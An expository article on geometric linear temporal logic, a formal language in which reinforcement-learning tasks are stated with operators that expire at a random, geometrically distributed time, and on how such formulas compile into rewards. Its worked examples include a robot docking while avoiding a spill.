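# Geometric linear temporal logic: task specifications whose time limits are random

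## Tasks stated as rewards and as temporal formulas

Geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL) is a formal language for stating the task of a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns to act by trying actions and observing what follows. Littman, Topcu and colleagues proposed it in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) as an alternative to the reward function, the numerical score engineers usually use to state such tasks. GLTL is a variant of linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977 to state how a program must behave over time. GLTL borrows from both reward functions and LTL, which rest on the same model of an environment.

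### Environments, policies and rewards

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

In an invented example, a robot has to reach its charging dock. Its MDP has four states: start, hall, kitchen and dock. In the start room the robot can wait, drive into the kitchen or drive into the hall. From the kitchen it reaches the dock on the next step. From the hall it reaches the dock with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it skids through a side door into the kitchen, where someone has spilt water. The dock is a terminal state, meaning the run ends there. Treating a terminal state as one the robot never leaves is convenient because it makes every run an infinite sequence of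 states.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. An MDP and a policy together determine how likely each possible run is.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward at step i counts γ^i times its face value. The agent should find the policy with the highest expected sum,

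R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Suppose the robot earns a single reward of +1 for reaching the dock, and γ is 0.9. Driving through the kitchen gets it there at step 2, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Driving through the hall is worth 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.729, or about 0.802, because one time in ten the robot skids and arrives a step later. The optimal policy therefore drives through the water. A designer who wants the robot to avoid the spill has to add a penalty of r for being in the kitchen. The two routes are then worth 0.81 − 0.9r and about 0.802 − 0.081r, so the hall is better once r exceeds roughly 0.01.

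Many textbooks count the reward function as part of the MDP. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use the MDP to describe only the environment. They define the objective used to score runs separately, and it may be a reward function or a logical formula.

### Propositions, labels and traces

The smallest parts of such a formula are atomic propositions, statements such as *goal* or *spill* that are either true or false at a given moment. A labelling function lists the propositions that hold in each state. For the robot, it gives {goal} for the dock, {spill} for the kitchen and the empty set {} for the other two states. On a physical machine, labelling depends on perception, so *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the labelling function as a set of event detectors.

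Replacing each state of a run by its label produces a trace. Three traces of the robot are enough to show how the logic works:

- through the hall without a skid: {}, {}, {goal}, {goal}, …
- through the kitchen: {}, {spill}, {goal}, {goal}, …
- waiting forever: {}, {}, {}, {}, …

### Linear temporal logic

LTL formulas combine propositions with the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and with four temporal operators. Some authors write the operators as letters, given here in brackets.

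- Next, ○φ (X): φ holds at the next step.
- Always, □φ (G): φ holds now and at every later step.
- Eventually, ◇φ (F): φ holds now or at some later step.
- Until, φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

Checked from step 0 on the first two traces, they give the following results.

| Formula | Through the hall | Through the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| ○spill | False: the label at step 1 is empty | True: *spill* holds at step 1 |
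| □¬spill | True: *spill* never holds | False: *spill* holds at step 1 |
| ◇goal | True: *goal* holds at step 2 | True: *goal* holds at step 2 |
| ¬spill U goal | True: *goal* holds at step 2, with no spill at steps 0 and 1 | False: the spill at step 1 comes before any *goal* |

The waiting robot shows how "always" differs from "until". Its trace satisfies □¬spill because the robot never moves and so never enters the spill, but it fails ¬spill U goal because "until" also requires the robot to reach the goal. Specifying only □¬spill would therefore allow the robot to stay in the start room forever.

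The exact definition that Yang and colleagues use needs only "next" and "until" as primitive temporal operators. Write w for a trace, w[k] for its label at step k, and w[k:] for the part of the trace from step k onwards. Then:

- w satisfies a proposition a if a is in w[0];
- w satisfies ○φ if w[1:] satisfies φ;
- w satisfies φ U ψ if there is some j ≥ 0 such that w[j:] satisfies ψ and, for every k < j, w[k:] satisfies φ.

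"Eventually φ" (◇φ) is shorthand for true U φ, and "always φ" (□φ) is shorthand for ¬◇¬φ, which means that φ never fails. The definition evaluates formulas on the whole remainder of the trace, not on single labels, so φ and ψ can themselves contain temporal operators. Much of what LTL can express depends on this nesting. Littman and colleagues list three standard patterns: progress, □◇g, where g happens infinitely often; response, □(b → ◇g), where every b is followed by some g; and stability, ◇□g, where g holds permanently from some point on.

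A larger example comes from Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey. An office robot must keep returning to two offices, must never be in the conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at least once:

□◇office1 ∧ □◇office2 ∧ □(busy → ¬conference) ∧ ◇break

In the survey's sample run, the robot begins in the storage room, reaches the first office at step 6 and the second at step 16, returns to them at steps 26 and 36, and later visits the break room. The conference room is busy throughout, and the robot stays out of it. Without the brackets after the third "always", the operator would apply to *busy* alone, and the clause would mean only that if the conference room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at step 0.

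### Satisfaction probability as the objective

A single run either satisfies a formula or violates it. A policy in an uncertain environment can produce many different runs, so its score is the satisfaction probability, the chance that the trace of a run satisfies the formula. This is P(L(w) satisfies φ), where L is the labelling function and w now denotes the run itself. The LTL objective is to choose the policy that maximizes this probability. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow formal specifications, still uses this objective.

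The robot satisfies the formula ¬spill U goal with probability 0.9 if it takes the hall route, and with probability 0 if it takes the kitchen route or waits forever. The hall route is therefore the best choice, and the designer doesn't have to tune a penalty.

With an ordinary discounted reward, the best action depends only on the current state, but Yang and colleagues point out that this fails for LTL in general, which complicates the search for a policy. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor, with a parcel at the left end and a door at the right end, and returns to the middle after visiting either end. The formula ○parcel ∧ ○○○door requires it to be at the parcel at step 1 and at the door at step 3, so it must go left from the middle cell at step 0 and right from the same cell at step 2. A policy that depends only on the current cell, and goes left with probability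 x, succeeds with probability x(1 − x), which is at most one quarter. A policy that remembers whether the robot has already visited the parcel succeeds every time. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) cites the established result that finite memory is enough for any LTL formula.

### Familiar control tasks as formulas

Littman and colleagues support their case for temporal logic by translating five standard test problems of reinforcement learning.

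| Task | What the agent must do | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Drive an underpowered car out of a valley to the top of a hill | ◇goal |
| Cart pole | Move a cart so that the pole hinged to it never falls | □¬fallen |
| Taxi | Pick up a passenger (p), then deliver the passenger (q) | ◇(p ∧ ◇q) |
| Pendulum swing-up | Swing a pendulum up and keep it there | ◇□upright |
| 4 × 3 grid | Reach the goal in one corner without entering the trap below it | ¬trap U goal |

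The nesting in the taxi formula fixes the order of events. The trace {q}, {p}, {}, {}, … satisfies ◇p ∧ ◇q, since both events happen, but not ◇(p ∧ ◇q), since no q follows the p. The order of operators also matters for the pendulum. A pendulum that keeps spinning passes the top on every turn, so it satisfies □◇upright but not ◇□upright, which requires it to eventually stay upright forever.

The translations are natural, but they do not exactly match the tasks as researchers usually run them. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page documents a version in which the agent loses one point at every time step until the car reaches the flag, and the run stops after 200 steps even if the car has not reached it. That reward favours speed, whereas a policy that takes a hundred steps and one that takes a hundred thousand satisfy the formula ◇goal equally. In cart pole, under a reward of +1 for each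 step that the pole stays up, a policy that drops it after ten thousand steps is far better than one that drops it after ten, but both violate □¬fallen.

In the Farama Foundation's version of the taxi task, the agent gains 20 points for a delivery and loses 1 for an ordinary step and 10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off. The formula contains none of these numbers, so the designer doesn't have to justify their relative sizes, but it also leaves illegal attempts unpunished. If the designer added □¬illegal, a single illegal attempt would make the whole run a failure. With rewards, the agent may sometimes do better overall by accepting the 10-point deduction. Such trade-offs are easier to express with rewards than with a plain LTL formula, which is either true or false of a run.

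### A language between the task and the reward

The 2017 paper argues that rewards are an excellent way to control what an agent does but a poor way to specify behaviour independently of the environment. Designers therefore need an intermediate language from which a reward function can be derived. The designer writes a formula, a mechanical procedure turns it into rewards, and an ordinary learning algorithm learns from them.

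Littman and colleagues grant that rewards work well when every outcome can be measured in one common unit, such as time, money or energy. Household tasks have no such unit for mishaps like the paper's examples, scuffing a wall and dropping a clean fork. The designer therefore guesses at penalties, lets the agent learn, checks the result and adjusts the penalties, and may have to repeat this process when the environment changes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives similar reasons for turning to logic, using the example of a robot that patrols between points while avoiding obstacles. A reward for that task is hard for people to interpret and may not match what they wanted.

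In the example of the robot and the spill, the kitchen penalties that work depend on the skid probability. When that probability is 0.1, any penalty between about 0.01 and 9.9 makes the hall the best choice. Below that range the robot drives through the water, and above it the risk of a skid outweighs the value of the dock, so the robot does best to stay in the start room. If polishing the hall floor raises the skid probability to 0.5, the range shrinks to between about 0.08 and 1.9. Penalties of 0.05 and 5 both worked before, but now the first sends the robot through the water and the second keeps it in the start room. Under the formula ¬spill U goal, the hall is the best choice in both cases, and would be for any skid probability below 1.

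This small example is only limited evidence. A penalty of 0.9 works here for every skid probability below 1, but a designer would have to solve the MDP to find that out, and the figure depends on the discount factor and the floor plan. The 2017 paper makes the stronger claim that in some environments no penalty produces the intended behaviour.

Littman and colleagues compare specifying behaviour to programming. The reward function is the program, the MDP is its input, the policy is its output, and reinforcement learning is the process that runs the program. A programmer expects one sorting routine to sort every list. A reward function whose penalties suit only one hallway lacks that generality, which they hope a formula will have. A formula about spills and docks has no meaning in a new building until someone supplies a labelling function that identifies them there, a step the comparison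 leaves out.

GLTL keeps the temporal operators of LTL but gives each one a constant probability of expiring at every step, so ◇goal means reaching the goal before a random time limit. Littman and colleagues made this change so that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy from finite experience, which plain LTL does not allow in general.

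## Temporal operators with a geometrically distributed time limit

In GLTL, the window of an "always", "eventually" or "until" operator is the series of steps during which the operator applies. At the end of each step, the window closes with probability θ, the expiration probability, regardless of what the agent has done or how long the window has been open.

### How long a window lasts

Suppose θ is 0.01. Every window covers step 0. At the end of that step it closes with probability 0.01. Otherwise it also covers step 1, after which it again closes with probability 0.01, and so on. To cover exactly k steps, a window has to stay open k − 1 times and then close, so its length K follows a geometric distribution:

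P(K = k) = (1 − θ)^(k−1) × θ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

To last longer than n steps, it only has to stay open n times:

P(K > n) = (1 − θ)^n

Adding up these second probabilities for n = 0, 1, 2, … gives the mean length, 1/θ, which is 100 steps here. The most likely length is one step. About half of the windows close within 69 steps, about one in ten closes within 10, and one in twenty lasts longer than 298.

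The geometric distribution is memoryless. If a window has already lasted m steps, the chance that it lasts at least another n is (1 − θ)^(m+n) / (1 − θ)^m = (1 − θ)^n, the same as for a new window. If windows last 100 steps on average, a window that has been open for 500 steps therefore still has 100 to go on average. No other distribution over whole numbers of steps has this property.

### Expiring eventually, always and until

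With a window of random length K, the three operators of Littman and colleagues mean the following. The subscript gives the expiration probability.

- Expiring eventually, ◇_θ φ: φ holds at some step in the window.
- Expiring always, □_θ φ: φ holds at every step in the window.
- Expiring until, φ U_θ ψ: ψ holds at some step in the window, and φ holds at every step before that.

When φ and ψ are plain propositions, the satisfaction probability on a fixed trace follows directly from the distribution of K. Suppose the goal first appears at step n, counting from 0. The trace satisfies ◇_θ goal if the window reaches step n, which requires K > n and has probability (1 − θ)^n. If the goal never appears, the probability is 0 because every window is finite.

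The probability for "until" is also (1 − θ)^n if φ holds at all n steps before ψ first holds. If φ fails at any of those steps, the probability is 0 however long the window is.

For "always", suppose a trace satisfies φ for n steps and then violates it. The trace satisfies □_θ φ only if the time limit K is at most n, which has probability 1 − (1 − θ)^n. A trace that never violates φ satisfies the formula with probability 1.

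With θ = 0.01, these formulas give:

| Steps n before the goal or the first violation | Eventually, until | Always |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.99996 |

In the standard control tasks, the time limit distinguishes between policies that score the same under plain LTL. A mountain-car policy that takes a hundred steps scores 0.366, while one that takes a hundred thousand scores almost 0. A cart-pole policy that drops the pole after ten steps scores 0.096, and one that drops it after ten thousand scores almost 1. For the robot that must reach its dock without touching the spill, the hall route's satisfaction probability is 0.9 × 0.99², or about 0.882. The kitchen route and waiting forever still score 0, so the hall remains the best choice.

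It also matters what happens if the goal arrives at the very step when the window closes. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, settle this by rewriting each expiring operator as an ordinary LTL formula with an extra proposition e, the expiration event, which comes true at each step with probability θ:

- ◇_θ ψ becomes ¬e U ψ;
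- □_θ ψ becomes ψ U (ψ ∧ e);
- φ U_θ ψ becomes (φ ∧ ¬e) U ψ.

In the formula for "eventually", e only has to be false before the goal is reached, so reaching the goal at the closing step still counts. In the formula for "always", ψ must also hold at the closing step, so a violation there counts as a failure. The 2017 construction gives the same values for these simple formulas. Yang and colleagues also allow "next", which has no time limit because it concerns only one step.

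Littman and colleagues use μ in two ways. In their opening example, μ is the chance that the operator continues for another step. They set it to 0.9, which gives a mean window of 10 steps. In the tables that define how to compile a formula, μ is the chance that the operator expires, so the same value would give a mean window of about 1.1 steps. For a goal at step 10, the satisfaction probability is about 0.35 under the first definition and one in ten billion under the second. In terms of θ, the chance of expiring, θ = 1 − μ in the opening example and θ = μ in the tables. Yang and colleagues define θ this way, but their sample formulas use θ = 0.9, which also gives a mean window of about 1.1 steps.

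### Why the window is geometric

A random time limit with a mean of 100 steps is harder to understand than a fixed limit of 100, but it removes the need to keep track of time. An agent learning to satisfy a formula needs a small machine that records how far the task has progressed. For ◇_θ goal, that machine needs only one working state, "window open, no goal yet", plus two end states for success and failure. It doesn't need to count steps, because an open window has the same chance θ of closing at each step, however many have already passed.

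For "reach the goal within 100 steps", the machine must record how many steps are left, which takes 100 working states. In a grid of 25 cells, the agent must then learn what to do in up to 2,500 combinations of cell and remaining time, compared with 25 for the expiring operator. Two such limits that start at different moments each need their own counter, which makes up to 250,000 combinations. Littman and colleagues say they chose geometric windows partly because the specification then needs extra states only for events, not for the passage of time.

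A fixed limit also makes the best action depend on how many steps remain. Suppose a robot at a junction can take a safe route to the dock in five steps, or a shortcut that takes two steps but turns out to be blocked 40% of the time. The robot should take the safe route if at least five steps remain, but only the shortcut can succeed if two, three or four remain. If the limit is instead an expiring window with θ = 0.01, the safe route succeeds with probability 0.951 and the shortcut with probability 0.588. These probabilities stay the same while the window is open, so the safe route remains the better choice.

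Other task languages for reinforcement learning use fixed time limits and add clocks to handle them. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines, which are finite automata that give rewards based on what has happened so far. The clocks let rewards also depend on the time between events. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) use a logic for real-valued measurements, with explicit time intervals on its operators. They add clock readings to the state the agent learns from. They report that earlier methods often added a history of recently visited states instead, which becomes prohibitively large for formulas that cover long periods.

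A geometric window cannot express an exact deadline, as the clocks can. If a battery dies after step 100, docking at step 99 succeeds and docking at step 101 fails. With θ = 0.01, a geometric window gives the two almost the same satisfaction probability, 0.370 and 0.362. It therefore suits a general preference for finishing sooner better than it suits a hard deadline.

Signal temporal logic requires the designer to set a time limit for every part of a task. If a limit is too short for the robot's hardware, no policy satisfies the formula, even though the robot can do the job. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) illustrates this drawback with a robot that has to put a beer in the fridge, and therefore uses a language in which time limits are optional.

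In GLTL, the designer must also choose a number for every operator, but a poor choice does less harm. If the fastest possible policy needs 150 steps, every policy scores 0 under a fixed limit of 100, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. With an expiring limit whose mean is 100, the fastest policy scores 0.221 and slower ones score less.

Another option is to end every run at the same fixed step and use a version of LTL for finite traces. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, note that this allows simple algorithms but gives some different tasks the same meaning. "Always eventually p" and "eventually always p" both mean that p holds at the last step. A pendulum that happens to pass the top at that step would count as balanced.

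### Discounting as random stopping

Random time limits are older than GLTL, because discounting rewards has the same effect as stopping at a random time. Suppose a run stops at the end of each step with probability 1 − γ, and the agent collects undiscounted rewards until then. The run reaches step i with probability γ^i, so the expected total reward equals the discounted sum. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove this equivalence and trace the observation back to Derman in 1970. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes discounting as a softened version of a fixed horizon, with an effective length of 1/(1 − γ). With θ = 1 − γ, this is the mean window 1/θ.

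An expiring "eventually" therefore has the same value as a single discounted reward of +1 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.9, the robot's two routes to the dock were worth 0.81 and about 0.802, and these are also the probabilities of satisfying ◇_θ goal with θ = 0.1. An expiring "always" corresponds to a discounted reward of θ for every step before the first violation, since

θ + θ(1 − θ) + … + θ(1 − θ)^(n−1) = 1 − (1 − θ)^n

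Apart from the factor θ, this is the usual discounted cart-pole reward of +1 per step. Littman and colleagues describe geometric windows as a generalization of discounting. Ordinary discounting applies one stopping time to the whole run, whereas GLTL gives each operator its own.

Ribera Borrell and colleagues caution that discounting and random stopping agree only in expectation. If an agent earns +1 at every step and γ is 0.99, its discounted total is always 100. Under random stopping, its total equals the number of steps before the run stops, which averages 100 but is 69 or less in about half of all runs.

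Recent work also covers stopping times that the agent can influence. Ribera Borrell and colleagues consider robots that run until they reach a target, so a better policy may change how long the run lasts. One form of their formula for improving the policy includes the expected run length, and leaving it out changes the size of each learning step. In most of their experiments, the formulas that account for random run lengths led to faster learning than the standard ones. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a geometric horizon that the agent cannot affect with a second chance of stopping that depends on the agent's state and action. GLTL uses only the first kind, so no action makes a window close earlier or later.

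### A random verdict and a graded score

When the robot reaches the goal at step 10, the formula ◇_θ goal with θ = 0.01 is true with probability 0.904. Whether it is true depends partly on the random time limit, so the result can differ even when the robot behaves in exactly the same way.

In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) obtain the same number without randomness. They wanted to measure the quality of hardware and software, where a system that answers requests promptly is better than one that answers after long waits, even though both satisfy "every request eventually gets a response". Their discounted LTL gives every trace a score between 0 and 1. A true proposition scores 1 and a false one 0. "Not" turns a score x into 1 − x, "or" takes the larger of two scores, and "and", which is defined from "not" and "or", takes the smaller. The discounted version of "eventually"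 multiplies the score at each step i by a factor η(i) that shrinks towards 0, and takes the largest result over all steps.

If η(i) is λ^i, "eventually" scores λ^n when the goal first appears at step n, and "until" scores the same if no violation comes before the goal. "Always" scores 1 − λ^n when the first violation comes at step n. With λ = 1 − θ, these scores equal the GLTL probabilities. Alur and colleagues applied discounted LTL to reinforcement learning and ranked policies by expected score. For a formula with a single temporal operator over propositions, such as ◇goal, ranking by GLTL's satisfaction probability gives the same order.

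Discounted LTL also allows factors that shrink in other ways, such as η(i) = 1/(i + 1). For "eventually", this matches a random window that closes with probability 1/2 after the first step, 1/3 after the second if it is still open, then 1/4, and so on. The chance of closing depends on how long the window has been open, so a machine simulating it would need a clock again.

### Two time limits in one formula

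The two logics give different numbers once a formula joins two temporal operators. In GLTL each operator has its own window, and the windows close independently. On a fixed trace, the probability that both parts of a conjunction hold is therefore the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose a first appears at step 10 and b at step 100, with θ = 0.01 and λ = 0.99:

| Formula | GLTL probability | Discounted LTL score |
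|---|---|---|
| ◇a | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| ◇b | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| ◇a ∧ ◇b | 0.331 | 0.366 |
| ◇a ∨ ◇b | 0.939 | 0.904 |

If the agent delays a until step 100 as well, the GLTL probability of the conjunction falls from 0.331 to 0.134. The discounted score stays at 0.366 because it is the lower of the two parts' scores. An agent trained on the discounted score therefore gains nothing by making a true sooner, as long as b comes later.

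The product rule applies to one trace at a time. If a and b both appear at step 0 in half of all runs and never appear in the other half, each part has probability 0.5 across all runs. So does the conjunction, but multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.25.

The difference is clearest for "always p and eventually not p", a formula that is unsatisfiable in plain LTL. Alur and colleagues analyze it for an agent that starts in a state where p holds and can leave at any time for a state where p never holds again. If the agent leaves after n steps, "eventually not p" scores λ^n and "always p" scores 1 − λ^n. The smaller of the two scores is largest when both equal 0.5, which for λ = 0.99 happens after about 69 steps.

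Under the GLTL definitions, the same agent satisfies the formula with probability (1 − θ)^n × (1 − (1 − θ)^n). When θ = 0.01, this also peaks after about 69 steps, but the peak is only 0.25. The "always" window must close before the agent leaves, and the "eventually" window must still be open when it leaves. At the peak, each has a chance of about one half. This calculation assumes that the agent cannot see the windows close. If both operators shared one window, the probability would be 0, because that window would have to be both closed and open when the agent leaves.

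With different expiration probabilities, the formula can describe a reasonable task. If the "always" window has a mean of 10 steps and the "eventually" window a mean of 1,000, the formula roughly means "keep p true for a short while, then make it false before too long". By the same calculation, an agent that leaves after 44 steps satisfies it with probability 0.948.

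## Compiling a formula into rewards and termination

Satisfaction probability ranks policies, but a standard learning algorithm needs rewards and a rule for when a run ends. Littman and colleagues get both by compiling the formula into a small machine, the specification MDP, which tracks the task while the agent acts. The machine has an initial state, an accepting end state for success and a rejecting end state for failure. Longer formulas add intermediate states. At every step, the machine reads the label of the environment's current state and makes one move.

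The compiled formula is an MDP mainly in form. Its "actions" stand for conditions, such as whether *goal* holds, and the agent influences them only by moving through the environment. The format is useful because its transitions can have probabilities, which the expiring operators need.

Compilation starts with the innermost parts of a formula and works outwards, building each machine from the machines for its components.

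### Propositions, "not" and "and"

The machine for a single proposition makes only one move. For *goal*, it accepts if the first label it reads contains *goal* and rejects otherwise.

To negate a formula, the construction swaps the accepting and rejecting states of its machine. The machine for ¬spill therefore accepts any label without a spill. The swap also works when the moves are random. For example, if the machine for φ accepts a trace with probability 0.3 and rejects it with probability 0.7, the machine for ¬φ accepts it with probability 0.7.

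For a conjunction, two machines run in parallel, and a state of the combined machine is a pair of their states. The combined machine rejects as soon as either component rejects, and accepts once both have accepted. The components make their random moves independently, so the satisfaction probabilities of two expiring operators multiply on a fixed trace.

Running machines in parallel can require many states. A conjunction of k "eventually" goals needs a working state for every nonempty set of goals that might still be missing, or 2^k − 1 in total. Two goals need 3 working states, and ten need 1,023.

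"Or" needs no construction of its own, because φ ∨ ψ means the same as ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ).

### Restarting the inner machine

The machine for *goal* finishes after one step, but the machine for ◇_θ goal must keep checking. The construction therefore restarts the inner machine whenever it finishes without determining whether the outer formula is true. The table shows what happens after each step, depending on the state of the inner machine for φ.

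| Inner machine | ◇_θ φ | □_θ φ |
|---|---|---|
| Has accepted | Accept | Restart the inner machine with probability 1 − θ, accept with probability θ |
| Has rejected | Restart the inner machine with probability 1 − θ, reject with probability θ | Reject |
| Is still running | Continue with probability 1 − θ, reject with probability θ | Continue with probability 1 − θ, accept with probability θ |

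For ◇_θ goal, the machine accepts when it reads a label with *goal*. After any other label, the window closes with probability θ and the machine rejects; otherwise, the window stays open and the machine checks the next label. For □_θ ¬spill, the machine accepts if the window closes before any spill occurs.

The last row matters only if φ takes more than one step to check. If the window closes during the check, "eventually" treats the unfinished check as a failure and "always" treats it as a success. Only one copy of the inner machine runs at a time, so restarting gives some nested formulas a different meaning than they have in LTL.

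"Until" has two inner machines, one for φ and one for ψ. In the last four rows of its table, the listed move happens with probability 1 − θ, and the outer machine rejects with probability θ.

| Machine for φ | Machine for ψ | φ U_θ ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Any state | Has accepted | Accept |
| Has rejected | Has not accepted | Reject |
| Has accepted | Is still running | Restart φ, continue ψ |
| Is still running | Has rejected | Continue φ, restart ψ |
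| Is still running | Is still running | Continue both |
| Has accepted | Has rejected | Restart both (corrected) |

The last row corrects an error in the 2017 paper. There, the machine moves to the pair "φ has accepted, ψ has rejected", but the construction has already removed every pair that contains an end state of either inner machine. As written, the table would fail on even the simplest formulas, such as ¬spill U_θ goal. In the start room, ¬spill accepts and *goal* rejects, so the machine would have no state to move to after its first step.

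Each neighbouring row restarts whichever inner machine has finished, which implies that both machines should restart here. The table for "eventually" confirms this. Littman and colleagues define ◇_θ ψ as true U_θ ψ, and the machine for "true" accepts at every step. When ψ rejects, the "eventually" table restarts the machine for ψ, so the "until" table has to do the same. With this correction, the "until" table gives the same satisfaction probability as the definition of "until".

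### The joint MDP

Combining the specification MDP with the environment gives a joint MDP whose states each consist of an environment state and a machine state, so the agent knows both where it is and how far the task has progressed. Every joint state in which the machine has accepted or rejected becomes a sink, which the run never leaves. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching an accepting sink and no other reward. An ordinary planning or learning algorithm can then look for the best policy.

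For the robot's formula ¬spill U_θ goal, the machine has one working state, "window open". With θ = 0.01, the values of the hall route are easy to work out backwards:

- In the hall, the window stays open with probability 0.99. The robot then reaches the dock with probability 0.9, which pays 1, or skids into the spill, which pays 0. The value is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891.
- In the start room, the window again stays open with probability 0.99, after which the robot is in the hall. The value is 0.99 × 0.891, or about 0.882.

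The expected total reward equals the satisfaction probability for every formula and policy. A run earns a total of 1 if the machine accepts and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total is the probability of acceptance.

Every run ends if all of the formula's temporal operators expire. When an outermost operator's window closes, its machine stops, even if the machines nested inside it are still running. A run with one outermost operator therefore lasts at most 1/θ steps on average.

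The expected reward equals the satisfaction probability only if the learning algorithm adds no discount of its own. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines such a discount for tasks that give a reward only at the end. If every run has the same length, discounting multiplies all scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. If runs can end early, a success at step T adds only γ^T to the score, so the discounted score understates the probability of success and favours faster policies.

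Runs of a joint MDP end early, and a GLTL formula already favours speed through θ, so an extra discount penalizes delay twice. Suppose one route always reaches the goal at step 10, while another reaches it at step 2 but fails 10% of the time. With θ = 0.01, their satisfaction probabilities are 0.904 and 0.882, so the reliable route is better. If the algorithm also discounts by γ = 0.99, the scores become 0.818 and 0.865, and it picks the riskier route. With the same θ and γ, a policy that never violates □_θ ¬spill scores only about 0.50, because the reward arrives when the window closes, usually many steps into the run.

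### Averaging out the random expiries

The most direct way to train an agent on the joint MDP is to draw a random number at every step to decide whether each window expires. For simple formulas this sampling is unnecessary, because θ is known and the learner can use the average result instead.

Let V be the probability of success from the current step onwards, while the window is still open. For ◇_θ goal:

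- if *goal* holds now, V = 1;
- otherwise, V = (1 − θ) × the expected V at the next step.

For □_θ ¬spill:

- if *spill* holds now, V = 0;
- otherwise, V = θ + (1 − θ) × the expected V at the next step.

In the last equation, θ is the chance that the window closes now, which counts as success. These are the standard equations for discounted rewards with γ = 1 − θ, so they give the familiar rewards. For "eventually", the reward is 1 at the goal, where the run ends. For "always", the reward is θ for each step before the first violation, which ends the run. "Until" works like "eventually", except that a violation before the goal ends the run with zero reward.

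*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses the same equivalence for a problem much like "until", in which a process has to reach a target before it dies out.

Averaging removes a lot of noise. Suppose a policy reaches the goal at step 100 in every run, and θ is 0.01. With sampled expiries, about 37% of runs earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so estimating the satisfaction probability with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,300 runs. With the averaged reward, a single run gives the exact value, which is about 0.366.

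Sampling expiries also ends many runs too soon to be informative. If the goal is 1,000 steps away, only about one run in 23,000 reaches it before the window closes. Without sampled expiries, every run of the same policy reaches the goal but earns a discounted reward of only 0.00004. Randomness in the environment remains in both cases.

The disadvantage is that runs no longer end by themselves. An agent that never finds the goal could wander forever, so in practice the designer has to cut runs off. With θ = 0.01, stopping after 459 steps changes the value by less than 0.01.

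*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses the equivalence in the other direction. It draws an endpoint from a geometric distribution and keeps only the reward at that endpoint, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) so that the average equals the usual discounted sum. Without this factor, a reward of 1 for each safe step gives the value of an expiring "always", if the rewards stop at the first violation.

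### When the agent can see a window close

A plain discount is enough only when every expiry ends the run. In a conjunction, a window that closes may instead move the machine to another working state. The learner knows the probabilities of the machine's possible moves, so it can still average over them, but it has to keep the working states separate. The agent can then respond when a window closes, which it could not do if it observed only the environment.

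With θ = 0.01 for both operators, seeing the time windows almost doubles an agent's chance of satisfying "always p and eventually not p". An agent that can't see them has to choose in advance when to leave the state where p holds, and its best satisfaction probability is 0.25. In the joint MDP, the agent sees the windows, so it can wait until the "always" window closes and then leave immediately. At each step, the chance that "always" closes while "eventually" stays open is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the chance that both stay open is 0.9801. The agent therefore succeeds with probability 0.0099 / (1 − 0.9801), or about 0.497.

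This calculation, which is not in the 2017 paper, shows a difference between the two versions of GLTL. In the 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues, a policy depends only on the history of environment states and actions, so it can't react to expiries, and 0.25 is the best possible result. The two versions give this formula the same satisfaction probability on any fixed trace, but their best policies differ. An agent trained on the 2017 joint MDP must also keep running the machine, including its random expiries, when it carries out the task.

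### The red-green grid task

Littman and colleagues demonstrate the construction on a grid of coloured cells. The agent has to reach a red cell without first entering a blue one, and then go to a green cell:

(¬blue U_θ red) ∧ ◇_θ (red ∧ ◇_θ green)

Suppose it passes through two blank cells, then a red, a blue and a green cell. The formula has three windows, one for "until", one for the outer "eventually" and one for the inner "eventually", which looks for green. With θ = 0.01, the transition tables give the following probabilities that no window closes too early.

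| Step | Cell | Windows that must stay open | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blank | "Until" and outer "eventually" | 0.99² |
| 1 | Blank | "Until" and outer "eventually" | 0.99² |
| 2 | Red | Outer and inner "eventually" | 0.99² |
| 3 | Blue | Outer and inner "eventually" | 0.99² |
| 4 | Green | None, as the machine accepts | 1 |

If no red cell comes later, the satisfaction probability is 0.99^8, or about 0.92. This figure is calculated from the tables and does not appear in the paper. Reaching red completes the "until" part, so the blue cell at step 3 does not violate it. The outer "eventually" remains incomplete because its inner formula still requires green. Both "eventually" windows therefore have to stay open at the red and blue cells, so each of those steps has two chances of failure.

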